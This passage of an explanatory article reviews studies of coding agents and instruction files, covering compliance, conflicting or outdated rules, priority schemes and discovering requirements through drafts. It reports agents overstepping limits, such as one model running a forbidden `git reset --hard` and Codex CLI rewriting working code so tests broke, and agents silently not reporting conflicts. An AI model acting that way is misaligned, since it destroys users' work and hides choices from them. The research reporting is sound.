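| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average. The p-value was 0.21, so a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the files had no effect. Most of the gain came from the weakest model, which solved 11 more tasks with the files, while Claude Code solved four fewer.

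Machine-written files lowered the average by about 2 points here and by 0.5 points on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no instruction files of their own. Neither change was significant (p = 0.37 and 0.87). These files raised the cost of the work by 23 and 20 per cent, respectively, and the developers' files raised it by about 19 per cent.

The developers' files did better than the machine-written ones by 4.2 points (p = 0.038). The 7 per cent margin given in the paper's introduction is the relative difference. This was the only significant result among four comparisons of success rates, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

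The files made little difference even though the agents did not simply ignore them. Agents used uv, a tool that installs Python packages and manages environments, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Part of this gap arises because the files that mention uv belong to projects that use it. But agents also used such tools more when the researchers added a file to the same set of tasks.

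Agents with an instruction file also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which explains at least some of the extra cost. The overviews did not help agents find the right place to work. Agents took about as many steps with an instruction file as without one to reach a file that the original developers had changed, though GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more with one. It spent some of those steps looking for the instruction file and rereading it, although the file was already in its context.

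A further experiment supports reserving the file for what the repository does not show. The researchers generated machine-written files as before, then deleted all other documentation from the projects and ran three of the four agents again. The machine-written files now raised success by 2.7 per cent on average and did better than the developers' files. A file that a model generates from a repository can only restate what the repository contains, so it was useful when the original documentation was gone but mostly repetitive otherwise.

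### What a null result can show here

The result is good evidence that a typical instruction file does not make agents much better at passing tests, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. The gain was 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21, which corresponds roughly to a range from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6. The projects were also all in Python, which models know well from training, and each agent tried each task only once per condition.

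The more important limitation is that the experiment hardly measured compliance with conventions. If the invoice export were one of its tasks, the rewritten description would specify the columns and the amount format, and the tests would compare the exported file with the expected one. An agent that wrote its own formatting code would pass, even though the team wants every amount to go through the helper.

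Rewriting the tasks also removed some gaps that an instruction file could have filled. For example, if the original change displayed messages to users, the specification had to include their exact text. When a developer asks for the same feature in one sentence, the agent has to find out how the project words its messages, and an instruction file might be the only place that explains it.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested the effect of rewriting task descriptions on SWE-bench. Without an instruction file, GPT-5.2 solved 57.0 per cent of the tasks with the original descriptions and 70.8 per cent with the new ones. Qwen3-30B-Coder's rate rose from 30.3 to 46.9 per cent. The model that rewrote the descriptions was given the correct solution, so it may have included hints, although the researchers found none when they inspected the descriptions of their own 138 tasks. Even so, better task descriptions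 seem to raise the success rate far more than instruction files do, as one would expect if tests mainly detect missing requirements.

The uv figures are the closest the experiment comes to measuring a convention. Here the instruction file clearly changed how agents worked but barely changed their success rate. Developers who want their agents to use uv would consider that change a success. The experiment doesn't show whether the files improved the code in ways a maintainer would value, because nobody judged the code on that basis. A direct test would have maintainers review changes without knowing which ones an agent had written with the file.

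Consistent with this reading, the researchers advise developers to include only instructions that go beyond the existing documentation, such as unusual conventions and non-functional requirements.

### A smaller test with two agents

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026) used the original pull-request descriptions as prompts, so it avoids the problem of rewritten tasks. But the person who makes a change usually writes its description, which may explain more than an ordinary request. Hidden tests again determined whether the agent had succeeded.

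The study compared agents with no instruction file, agents with the full AGENTS.md in context throughout, and agents given a hint to consult a set of topic pages, which they could open as needed. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, each task three times per condition.

| Condition | Claude Code, success rate (%) | Codex, success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
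| No file | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Full file always present | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Topic pages on request | 55.6 | 52.9 |

None of these differences is significant, but the study was too small to reliably detect a realistic effect. In its simulation, 17 tasks were enough to detect a 30-point improvement only 57 per cent of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Adding new tasks would help much more than repeating the same ones, because tasks vary so much in difficulty. On most of the tasks, an agent either always succeeded or always failed, which leaves little room for any file to help.

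The study isn't a fully independent confirmation of the earlier result, because it took some of its candidate projects from Gloaguen and colleagues. At least one project, a compiler called opshin, appears in both studies.

Opshin is a good example of what an instruction file can do. Its AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file always present, and 1.67 times with the same text available on request. The average duration fell from 2,689 seconds without the file to 2,066 and 2,032 seconds, respectively.

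The comparison covers only a handful of tasks and isn't statistically significant, and the author found it while looking for explanations after the experiment. Codex also took about the same time in every condition. Still, the explanation is believable, because an agent that lacks the warning can learn how slow the suite is only by running it. Anyone on the team could have told the agent, but the success rate doesn't measure the time that would save.

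### Rules over a long session

Even when a team writes a convention down, the agent may follow it less reliably as the session goes on. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this decline depends on where a rule comes from. A simulated developer requests each of the benchmark's 100 software projects in stages, over an average of seven turns. Some rules are in a repository policy file such as CLAUDE.md, and others are in the developer's messages.

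They score each turn in two ways. With *Cₜ* for the set of rules in force at turn *t*, and *zₜⱼ* equal to 1 if the agent kept rule *j* and 0 if it didn't,

$$\mathrm{CSR}_t = \frac{1}{|C_t|}\sum_{j} z_{t,j} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{C\text{-}ISR}_t = \prod_{j} z_{t,j}$$

The first score is the share of rules the agent followed, and the second is 1 only if it followed them all. The best of 11 models, GLM-5.2, followed 80.4 per cent of the rules on average but followed all of them in only 12.7 per cent of turns. Each turn had about 13 rules, and an agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of following each one would follow all 13 only about 5 per cent of the time. An agent given a dozen written conventions will therefore probably break at least one in most turns, even if it follows each rule fairly well.

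Compliance fell as the sessions went on. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 82.4 per cent of the rules in the first two turns and 76.2 per cent in turns nine and ten, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 81.6 to 58.2 per cent. Across the models, compliance declined much less for rules from the policy file than for rules from user messages.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to user messages. Users could replace their earlier rules during a session, and agents found replacements harder to follow than additions, whereas the rules in the policy file never changed. A second experiment avoids this problem. On 30 of the projects, the researchers moved the rules from the policy file to either the system prompt (the standing instructions that a harness gives the model) or the user's first message. Agents usually followed the rules best when they were in the file. The sample is small, and the paper does not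 explain the advantage. One possibility is that Claude Code, which ran all the models, presents such files to the model with special emphasis.

The rules are artificial. One requires exactly four comment lines in every code file, and another requires each reply to end with "meow~". The agents also built their projects from scratch, so no existing code could serve as a reminder of a rule or conflict with it. The billing team's rule about amounts should be easier to follow because there are dozens of examples of it.

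Agents had almost no trouble with rules about file encodings and locations. They did much worse at keeping names and programming style consistent across a project, and at following rules about the order of their actions. Gloaguen and colleagues reported that agents followed instruction files well, but they looked mainly at whether agents used the tools a file named, which is probably one of the easier instructions to follow.

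### Turning a convention into a check

Linters can check many naming rules, which are among the rules agents follow poorly. The billing team could also write a test that exports a known invoice and expects 1234.50 in the amount column. If an agent writes 123450, the test fails, and the failure message can name the formatting helper. The agent then sees the convention when it needs it, however long the session has lasted. The same test works for a new human colleague.

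Watanabe and colleagues describe a case in which a program began to check what had been a habit. An agent's pull request had broken the automatic checks, and the revision added a script to enforce consistent version numbers across the files that the project builds.

Failed checks are common in rejected pull requests. Ehsani and colleagues attributed 99 of the 562 rejections they studied to CI or test failures, and Abujadallah and colleagues attributed 21 of 306. Across about 33,600 agentic pull requests, each additional failed check was associated with roughly 15 per cent lower odds of merging. For a pull request with the average 71 per cent chance of merging, that is a drop to about 68 per cent. This is a correlation, and the failures include ordinary bugs and infrastructure faults as well as broken conventions.

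An agent can learn from a check only if it can run the check or see the result. When the checks run on a server after the agent has finished, a person sees the result instead and may just close the pull request. Abujadallah and colleagues suggest giving agents clearer instructions on how to run tests, but such instructions can add to the cost of running the agent. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing section from machine-written files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21 per cent on their own tasks and 16 per cent on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. An agent can often work out the ordinary test command, so a testing section is most useful when the project needs something unusual.

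Checks can also become weaker. In one revision that Watanabe and colleagues describe, a linter didn't work with a newer version of the programming language, so the developers removed some of its rules and let the build continue when the linter failed. They meant this to be temporary, but until someone restores the full set, an agent can break one of the removed rules without getting any warning.

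Some conventions can't be turned into automated checks. Running opshin's 20-minute test suite four times doesn't make an agent's code any worse, so a linter has nothing to flag. Tests in the billing repository can't easily check whether the accountants' scripts still work if those scripts are on the accountants' own computers. A sentence in the instruction file may be the only warning the agent gets about such things.

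## Constraints that conflict

A warning in an instruction file is no longer enough when someone asks for the opposite. Suppose the billing team writes in AGENTS.md that agents must never rename columns in the invoice table, and the owner asks an agent to rename one. The agent has read both instructions but can't follow both, and nobody has decided which takes priority.

### Contradictions, outdated instructions and competing goals

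The column request is a plain contradiction between two instructions. Contradictions also occur within a single file. For *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files of 100 popular open-source projects. A language model flagged 28 files as contradictory, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 of them. One file told agents to put interface components in `packages/ui/components`, and later told them to create new ones in `packages/components`. About 80 per cent of the contradictory files had 200 lines or more, compared with 42 per cent of all the files. Session logs rarely show developers complaining about contradictory instructions, but developers may not know that their file contains any.

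An outdated instruction was correct when somebody wrote it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, give the example of a team that switches its progress messages from Python's `print` to its logging system but leaves the old rule in CLAUDE.md. In one of the real cases they found, the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, but for 13 days a project file for coding agents still listed version 18.

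Competing goals are different because both demands are current and reasonable, as with the full invoice history and the two-second limit. The team could exempt exports from the limit, shorten the history, or prepare the file in the background and email a link, but each option involves a tradeoff.

A precedence rule written in advance can resolve a contradiction ("the project file outranks a single request") or an outdated instruction ("existing code outranks documentation"). It works poorly for competing goals, because the right trade-off depends on how long the histories are and how many customers need all of them. The owner may not be able to decide alone. If another team set the two-second limit to keep the product responsive for everyone, someone with authority over both the export and the limit should decide.

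To handle any of these conflicts properly, an agent has to:

1. notice that it can't meet all the demands;
2. work out who made each demand and what it covers;
3. apply a stated priority, if there is one for this case;
4. otherwise report the conflict and ask.

An agent that fails at any of these steps usually delivers work that meets one demand and a reply that doesn't mention the other.

### Noticing a conflict and telling the user

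The most detailed evidence on noticing conflicts comes from general writing tasks. For *ConInstruct* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 requests for things like emails, travel plans and stories. GPT-4o added constraints such as length, format and style, then drafted new constraints that contradicted them, and human annotators corrected its work. One request asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. The researchers added one contradiction at a time to produce 864 conflicting requests, which they compared with the 100 consistent ones.

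Strong models did well when the researchers asked them directly whether a request contained a conflict. The score was

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of real conflicts the model found, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of conflicts it missed. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3. On five of the nine types of conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored exactly 88.5, which is what 100 hits, no misses and 26 false alarms would give (200/226). It apparently found every conflict of those types, but also saw a conflict in about a quarter of the consistent requests.

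Models mentioned conflicts much less often when the researchers simply gave them the request to carry out. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but mentioned the conflict in only 45 per cent of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36 per cent, and in the other 9 per cent it made the choice itself and said so.

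He and colleagues then added a prompt telling models to check for conflicts and ask about them. The percentages below are based on 100 requests with one conflict and 100 with none.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked about a conflict that didn't exist, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 96 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 96 | 53 |
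| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 82 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 84 | 22 |

False alarms become a bigger problem when real conflicts are rare. If 5 requests in 100 contained a conflict, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would ask about 4 of them and also raise about 27 needless questions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at telling real conflicts from false ones. Requests with six kinds of constraint may also cause more false alarms than ordinary coding requests.

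Xu and Wu tested current coding agents on outdated instructions. They built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code followed one set of conventions and the instruction file specified another. Each project came with a feature request that didn't mention conventions but required four or five choices between the two. They used 16 kinds of choice and varied which convention was in the code and which was in the instruction file, so a model's bias toward one convention can't explain the results. Claude Code and Codex CLI attempted each project twice, for a total of 160 runs in this condition.

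The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices and the code in 4.2 per cent. They differed greatly in what they told the user. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies, although it had followed the file in most of its choices. In one reply, it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as though the code were at fault. A user who read these replies would learn of the conflict only after the agent had written the new code.

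Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80 replies. In 60 runs it followed the file without comment, and in the other 20 it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. This is worse for teams than one mismatched function, because an outdated sentence led the agent to break working code.

### Which demand wins?

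Model developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank text returned by tools. This makes it harder for text planted in a web page or a file to take control of an agent. Xu and Wu think it also explains why agents follow outdated instruction files. Claude Code and Codex CLI put the instruction file in a user message, while the existing code reaches the model only as tool output. The hierarchy ranks sources by how far the model should trust them, regardless of which is up to date.

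The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. A direct test would deliver the same outdated line once as an instruction and once as tool output. Claude Code also made an exception that the hierarchy alone doesn't predict. When the conflict was about how to represent money or handle configuration, it followed the file in fewer than half of its choices.

A second experiment, in *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on OctoBench-Conflict, a separate set of 32 coding tasks. Each task had one pair of contradictory demands, drawn from two of three sources: the user's request, the system prompt and the project's instruction file. The researchers stated no order of priority, and a language model judged which demand the agent had followed.

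| Sources in conflict | How often the first one won, from lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|
| System prompt against instruction file | 61.1–94.4 |
| User's request against instruction file | 66.7–95.7 |
| User's request against system prompt | 39.6–64.0 |

An instruction file takes precedence over existing code, but a direct request usually overrides the file. If the owner asks an agent that follows this order to rename an invoice column, the agent will probably rename it, and the accountants will find out when their scripts stop working.

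The percentages in the first row are consistent with about 18 runs per model, so small differences between models mean little. Agents also break some rules when nothing contradicts them, so the conflict may not have caused all of the file's losses.

The content of a demand mattered as well as its source. The next table shows how often four of the models obeyed the system prompt when the user asked for the opposite. The command in the last column, `git reset --hard`, can permanently discard the user's uncommitted changes.

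| Model | No emoji (%) | Under 300 words (%) | Never run `git reset --hard` (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 67 | 100 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 100 | 33 | 0 |

Six of the eight models always refused the destructive command. ChatGLM-4.6 took what looked like precautions, such as checking the state of the repository, and then ran it. These cases come from real coding tools, but emoji and word limits concern how an agent talks to its user, so they provide little evidence of how it would choose between two designs for an export.

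Gemini 3 Pro's refusal is a good example of working out what each demand covers. The user wanted to undo three commits, and Gemini suggested a "soft" reset, which undoes the commits but keeps their changes. That would give the user what they wanted without running the forbidden command. The column request might have a similar solution. If the owner only wants a clearer heading in the exported file, the agent can change the heading and leave the database column alone. The agent has to find out what the owner wants the new name for before it decides which demand to follow.

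### The effect of position

When demands conflict, which one a model follows depends partly on factors other than their content. A system prompt usually comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy, so a test that only sets it against another source can't show which of these properties matters. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (*Position, Role or Label?*, 2026) kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its position, the role of the message that carried it, and the label on the text.

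The researchers used 1,080 short scenarios, each with two to five incompatible instructions. In one, five sources each gave a different rule for capitalising field names. Other scenarios were about which tool to call first, where to write a file, the order of three steps, and whether to refuse an action. The researchers ran 14 openly available models from the Qwen and gpt-oss families, most of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations. A program scored the 1,887,356 replies.

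When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that obeyed either one. When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the earlier one in 23 to 63 per cent. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line, every Qwen configuration followed the later line in most cases, but the two gpt-oss models followed the policy in 63 and 76 per cent of cases.

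In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy took precedence less often in an opening system message than the same labelled text did in an opening user message. The difference was 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations. The system role may have weakened the policy, but the surrounding text could also explain the difference, because the system message contained the tool definitions as well.

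He et al. found the opposite effect within a single message, where the later of two conflicting constraints was more likely to be followed. The two studies used different models and kinds of task, and their disagreement is a good reason not to rely on position. Putting the most important rule at the top of AGENTS.md may make one model more likely to follow it and another less likely.

At most 2.92 per cent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, though Laddha and colleagues searched for fixed phrases and may have missed some. This shows that a user can't assume an agent will mention a conflict. It doesn't contradict the finding that Claude Code reported a conflict in 79 of 80 runs, because the study didn't test the models behind Claude Code or Codex CLI, and its scenarios resemble a coding agent's actions but contain one-line instructions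 and no existing code.

### Can agents follow a stated priority?

If the person who writes the instructions also ranks them, an agent doesn't have to guess who matters more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested this with 853 tasks, 427 of them in coding. They attached a priority number to each instruction and began the prompt with a general rule for settling conflicts. In any group *G* of instructions that contradict each other, the agent should follow

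$$\text{winner}(G) = \underset{i \in G}{\arg\min}\; p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the priority number of instruction *i*, so the lowest number wins. If priority 3 asks for four-space indentation, priority 7 for tabs and priority 9 for two spaces, the agent should use four spaces.

Each coding task combined a short programming problem with 12 style instructions at up to 12 levels of priority. The code had to pass its tests and follow every instruction that was not overridden by a higher-priority one, an average of six per task. The best model over all 853 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 42.7 per cent, and GPT-5.4 on 39.4 per cent.

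On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 60.9 per cent with high reasoning effort. This sounds worse than it is, because one mistake fails the whole task. An agent that followed each of six instructions independently 92 per cent of the time would score about the same. But with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 scored only 15.5 per cent, so even a clear ranking of instructions takes some reasoning to apply.

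Zhang and colleagues found that models became less accurate as the ranking of instructions grew longer. They compared tasks with 6 levels and no conflicts to tasks with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts, keeping the number of instructions that took priority the same. Accuracy dropped by between 6.8 and 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. When they replaced the ranks with scores, where a higher number means higher priority, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points.

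Real projects seldom need 12 levels, and agents do better with a simple ranking. When Laddha and colleagues tagged two conflicting lines with priorities, gpt-oss-120b followed the higher one in 94 per cent of the replies that followed one of them. The largest Qwen model did so in 76 per cent without extended reasoning and 95 per cent with it, while the smallest Qwen model did little better than chance. No configuration reached 95 per cent when the researchers also counted usable replies that followed neither line.

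Xu and Wu repeated their 160 runs after adding one sentence to the user's global instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code wherever code and documentation disagreed and to list each inconsistency in its final reply.

| Outcome | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
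| Claude Code replies that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI replies that reported the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

This sentence gives the team a list of lines to correct, but it doesn't make the agent stop and ask, as the prompt in *ConInstruct* does. Every project in the experiment contained real conflicts, so the result doesn't show how often agents would report conflicts that don't exist.

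### A written rule or a question?

A written rule resolves a conflict the same way every time and works without a user present. The agents in this last experiment ran unattended, so nobody would have answered a question. With a rule, the user also doesn't have to settle the same disagreement in every session. For outdated instructions, the evidence for a rule is better than the evidence for dialogue, the channel predicted for conflicts in the table at the start.

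But "existing code wins" is the wrong rule when the code is out of date rather than the file. For example, the billing team is moving to a new formatting helper, but most files still call the old one. If the team updates AGENTS.md to require the new helper, an agent given Xu and Wu's sentence may well keep using the old one. Their experiment doesn't cover this, because the file was out of date in every project.

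*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) shows why a team might want agents to follow its written standards even where the code conflicts with them. The paper examined ten points on which a standard and the code could disagree, such as whether to store money in whole cents, and counted how often agents chose the better form. They chose it in 100 per cent of decisions when the standard was correct, 33 per cent when there was no standard, and 0 per cent when the standard specified the worse form. Deleting an outdated standard therefore brings only part of the improvement that correcting it would. If agents must always follow the code over the documents, they may also ignore correct standards wherever the code doesn't yet meet them.

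Rules can also conflict with each other. "Existing code wins" and "the most recent instruction wins" both sound sensible, but they lead to opposite decisions about the new helper. The team could add a third rule to rank the first two, then a fourth for exceptions. The many-tier results suggest that agents will follow such a ranking less reliably as it grows. They also don't show who should do the ranking, because Zhang and colleagues assigned the priorities at random.

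Asking gets an answer that fits the situation. The owner may not know about the accountants' scripts and may drop the request on hearing about them, whereas a rule that ranks the owner above the file would have the agent carry out the request anyway. But a question helps only if the agent notices the conflict before it starts work and reaches someone who can settle it. The false alarms in *ConInstruct* suggest that an instruction to ask about every conflict would soon annoy people.

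For small conventions, such as whether to use `print` or logging, it seems better for the agent to follow a rule and report its choice at the end, since a wrong guess is easy to correct. But renaming the column could break scripts that the agent can't see, so the agent should ask first, even if a general rule favours the owner.

These experiments all test incompatible commands, such as tabs or spaces, and score which one the agent obeyed. None tests competing goals, where someone has to weigh one benefit against another and might find a compromise. The case for asking about the two-second limit therefore rests on reasoning. Nobody has made the decision yet, so the agent has nothing to look up and no sound basis for a guess.

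The agent can still make the owner's decision easier by giving specifics and options instead of only reporting that the requirements conflict. For example, it could say that the largest customers' histories take nine seconds to export, and ask whether the export should exceed the limit, stop at two years or arrive by email. If the limit belongs to another team, the agent should say so, because the owner may otherwise approve an exemption they have no authority to give.

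Once the right person has decided, the decision belongs in the task specification, worded to cover only this export. A rule in AGENTS.md that completeness matters more than speed would apply to every page of the product, and the next agent might use it to justify a search page that takes nine seconds to load.

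## Needs that nobody knew about until they saw the software

The owner could settle the two-second limit because somebody had stated both demands, but nobody has mentioned the leading zeros that spreadsheet programs will strip from the invoice numbers.

A task specification can't prevent this loss, because it contains only what its author thought about. The agent can't ask about the need either, since it would have to know the topic to write the question. If it asked whether there was anything else it should know, the owner would have nothing to react to and would truthfully answer no.

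Very careful specifications have the same limit. Kwan and Berry's *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of studies on requirements work, describes a system that the UK Ministry of Defence commissioned to show when helicopters can operate from ships. Its engineers wrote the specification in a mathematical notation and proved it consistent. The proofs found 16 per cent of all the faults with 2.5 per cent of the effort. But tests of the whole system found another 21.5 per cent, and most of those faults came from the requirements, not the code. A proof can show that requirements agree with each other, but not that they are what the crew needs. Some of these faults were presumably ordinary mistakes rather than unknown unknowns.

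### What changes when there is a draft to look at

A draft export helps the owner find missing requirements because noticing what looks wrong is easier than recalling requirements from memory. For example, an owner who would never have thought to mention leading zeros can see that "417" looks wrong beside a printed invoice numbered 000417.

Running the draft also exposes side effects that no description of the exported file would reveal. Suppose the product marks an invoice as seen whenever a customer's session opens it, and sends no reminders for seen invoices. The export opens every invoice, so the reminders stop even though the file is correct.

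Real data is also messier than the examples people invent. One customer's name contains a line break, another has refunds with negative amounts, and a third has 40,000 invoices.

Finally, seeing the file may change what the owner wants. For example, they may realize that the product could email the same file to the customer's accountant every month.

Unlike the other discoveries, the monthly email is a new wish, and its absence was doing no harm. The need to keep the zeros already existed, because losing them would damage customers' records whether or not anybody noticed. Both requests sound the same in conversation ("can it also..."), but a discovered need means the draft is wrong, while a new wish is extra work that the owner can weigh against everything else. Someone who knows spreadsheets could have predicted the lost zeros, but nobody could have asked about a wish the owner didn't have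 yet.

All of this depends on someone using the draft the way customers will. The zeros are still there in a plain text editor, so an agent that checks its export by reading the file as text will find nothing wrong.

### Seven student teams build the same program

Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, compared the two ways of working directly. In 1982, seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, had ten weeks to build an interactive program that estimated the cost of software projects. Four teams had to write a requirements specification and a design specification first. The other three had to demonstrate a working prototype by the midpoint. The researchers then tried out the finished programs and rated them from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, a follow-up that shares an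 author with the original, give these averages:

| Approach | Lines of code | Hours of work | Functionality | Robustness | Ease of use | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying (4 teams) | 3,391 | 584 | 6.08 | 5.13 | 3.25 | 3.71 |
| Prototyping (3 teams) | 2,064 | 325 | 4.78 | 3.89 | 4.67 | 4.89 |

The four ratings add up to almost the same total for both groups, but the prototyping teams did about 45 per cent less work. Experience may explain part of that difference. The prototyping teams' members had been programming for an average of 53 months, compared with 36 in the specifying teams, and had used Pascal, the project's language, for 18 months, compared with 7.

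The ease-of-use scores fit the idea that people discover needs by trying things out, since the prototyping teams had a running interface with half their time left, but nobody counted discoveries. The project had no outside customer, and the formulas came from a published book, so the interface was the main thing left to design, which is where prototypes should help most.

The robustness scores suggest that a draft tends to miss how the software should handle errors. People usually demonstrate a prototype by doing what works, whereas writing a specification gives them a reason to think about wrong input. The invoice owner will see the missing zeros in a sample file, but not what happens when the connection drops halfway through a download.

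Berry and Wing (1984) suggest that both methods also work because a team writing the final program is thinking the problem through for the second time. This fits the nearly equal totals but doesn't explain why one group's programs were sturdier and the other's easier to use, so what the teams did on the first pass seems to have mattered too.

Mathiassen and colleagues had two further teams, with five students in all, build the same program at Aalborg University in 1990. These teams mixed the methods: in each cycle they looked for the biggest risk and wrote a specification or built a prototype to deal with it. Their average ratings were 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning, all higher than either earlier group's. But they also worked an average of 743 hours per team, had better tools and helped to design the experiment, and two of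 their three raters were their supervisors. Mathiassen and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute scores. Still, the mixed teams had no obvious weakness, which modestly supports using both methods.

Evidence from industry also favours showing something early, though only as a correlation. MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues (2003) studied eight development practices in 29 projects. According to Kwan and Berry, projects with early prototypes had higher productivity and fewer defects reported by customers. Projects with more complete requirements specifications were also more productive, but that advantage disappeared once the analysis included the other practices. Kwan and Berry complain that the paper doesn't explain its statistics well enough for others to check them.

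One of their own cases seems to favour the opposite approach, but its long specification came after the customer had used prototypes built by earlier students. The customer, Berry, knew what he wanted from a drawing program partly because he had seen several attempts at it. The developer planned to spend two months on the requirements, and he made her spend almost five, in which she wrote eleven versions of the user's manual. Design, programming and testing then took about four months instead of the planned seven, and she finished on time.

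### What fifty surveyors did not tell the developers

DNV, a company that inspects ships, has about 1,000 surveyors and was replacing the software that supports their inspections. Its developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and, every two or three months, had members of the same group try out new features over video calls. They could also contact these surveyors with questions. The developers still felt they were guessing, and one admitted to having no idea what a tanker looked like.

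Sporsem and colleagues interviewed nine people, including four developers and three surveyors, and spent more than 80 hours watching seven surveyors at work. They crawled through storage tanks with the surveyors, climbed crane towers and sat through long drives to remote ports.

The surveyors' days turned out to be full of short, unpredictable breaks, such as waiting for the crew to measure the gas in some tanks before anyone could enter. Surveyors used these breaks to record the problems they had found. DNV expected them to do this in its application, but that took many taps through menus, and the application's names for parts of the ship didn't always make sense to them. So they took photographs or made notes by hand. In interviews, they had described their work in general terms and left out details like these.

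The observers also learned that the software had a social use. A surveyor and a captain often plan the day around a checklist or a drawing on the surveyor's screen, and a crew that gets on well with the surveyor opens hatches and stops maintenance work. Surveyors hadn't mentioned this because they thought it irrelevant to developers. DNV had added a chat function to save useful conversations about difficult problems, but surveyors had those conversations by telephone.

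Sporsem and colleagues count the short breaks among the unknown unknowns, and the captains and telephone calls among the things users know but don't say. The difference between the two categories is small. Every surveyor who reached for a notebook knew that the application was too slow, but nobody had worked out the requirement, which is roughly that a surveyor must be able to record a problem during a gas test.

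This case also counts against a simple version of the prediction that reaction to output reveals unknown unknowns. DNV's surveyors had been reacting to output for months, but on video calls, where they sat at a desk with time to spare and no interruptions. The need appeared only when the software was used under the conditions of the job. A coding agent can't go aboard a ship, so the closest equivalent is for the user to use a draft during an ordinary working day and report what got in the way.

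Watching people work requires travel, safety equipment and developers' time, and what happens during a visit is partly luck. Sporsem and colleagues reply that even a few days were valuable, and that luck matters less if the aim is to understand the work instead of collecting requirements. They may well be right about ships, but they didn't measure whether the visits led to better software, and they report no comparison with spending the same money on more interviews.

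### Goals that grow on the screen

Coding agents let people react to running software within minutes. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, studied what this does to people's plans. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI system and judging the result, with little attention to the code. They analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers talked through their work on four projects. In every project the creator's ideas grew beyond the original plan, but not all of the additions were discoveries of the same kind:

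| What happened | How it fits the distinction |
|---|---|
| While testing a chat application, its creator found that it needed a stop button | An existing need that use revealed |
| The creator of a diagram saw the first version and decided to animate it | A new wish |
| A draft website for job applicants had no login button, though its creator had planned user accounts | A known requirement that the draft left out |
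| The same website had a box showing a completion rate, which the creator removed | A rejected suggestion from the AI system |

The second column is an interpretation, because Sarkar and Drosos don't classify these events. The sample is also tiny and consists of programmers who film themselves working with models from early 2025. It shows that output can reveal needs and create wishes, but not how often either happens.

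Having to build features used to discourage people from adding them. Kwan and Berry report that in the 1982 experiment, teams writing specifications welcomed new features because each was "just another sentence in the spec", while teams building prototypes said they would add them if they had time. With an agent, people can request a feature by writing little more than a sentence, so they are probably less restrained now.

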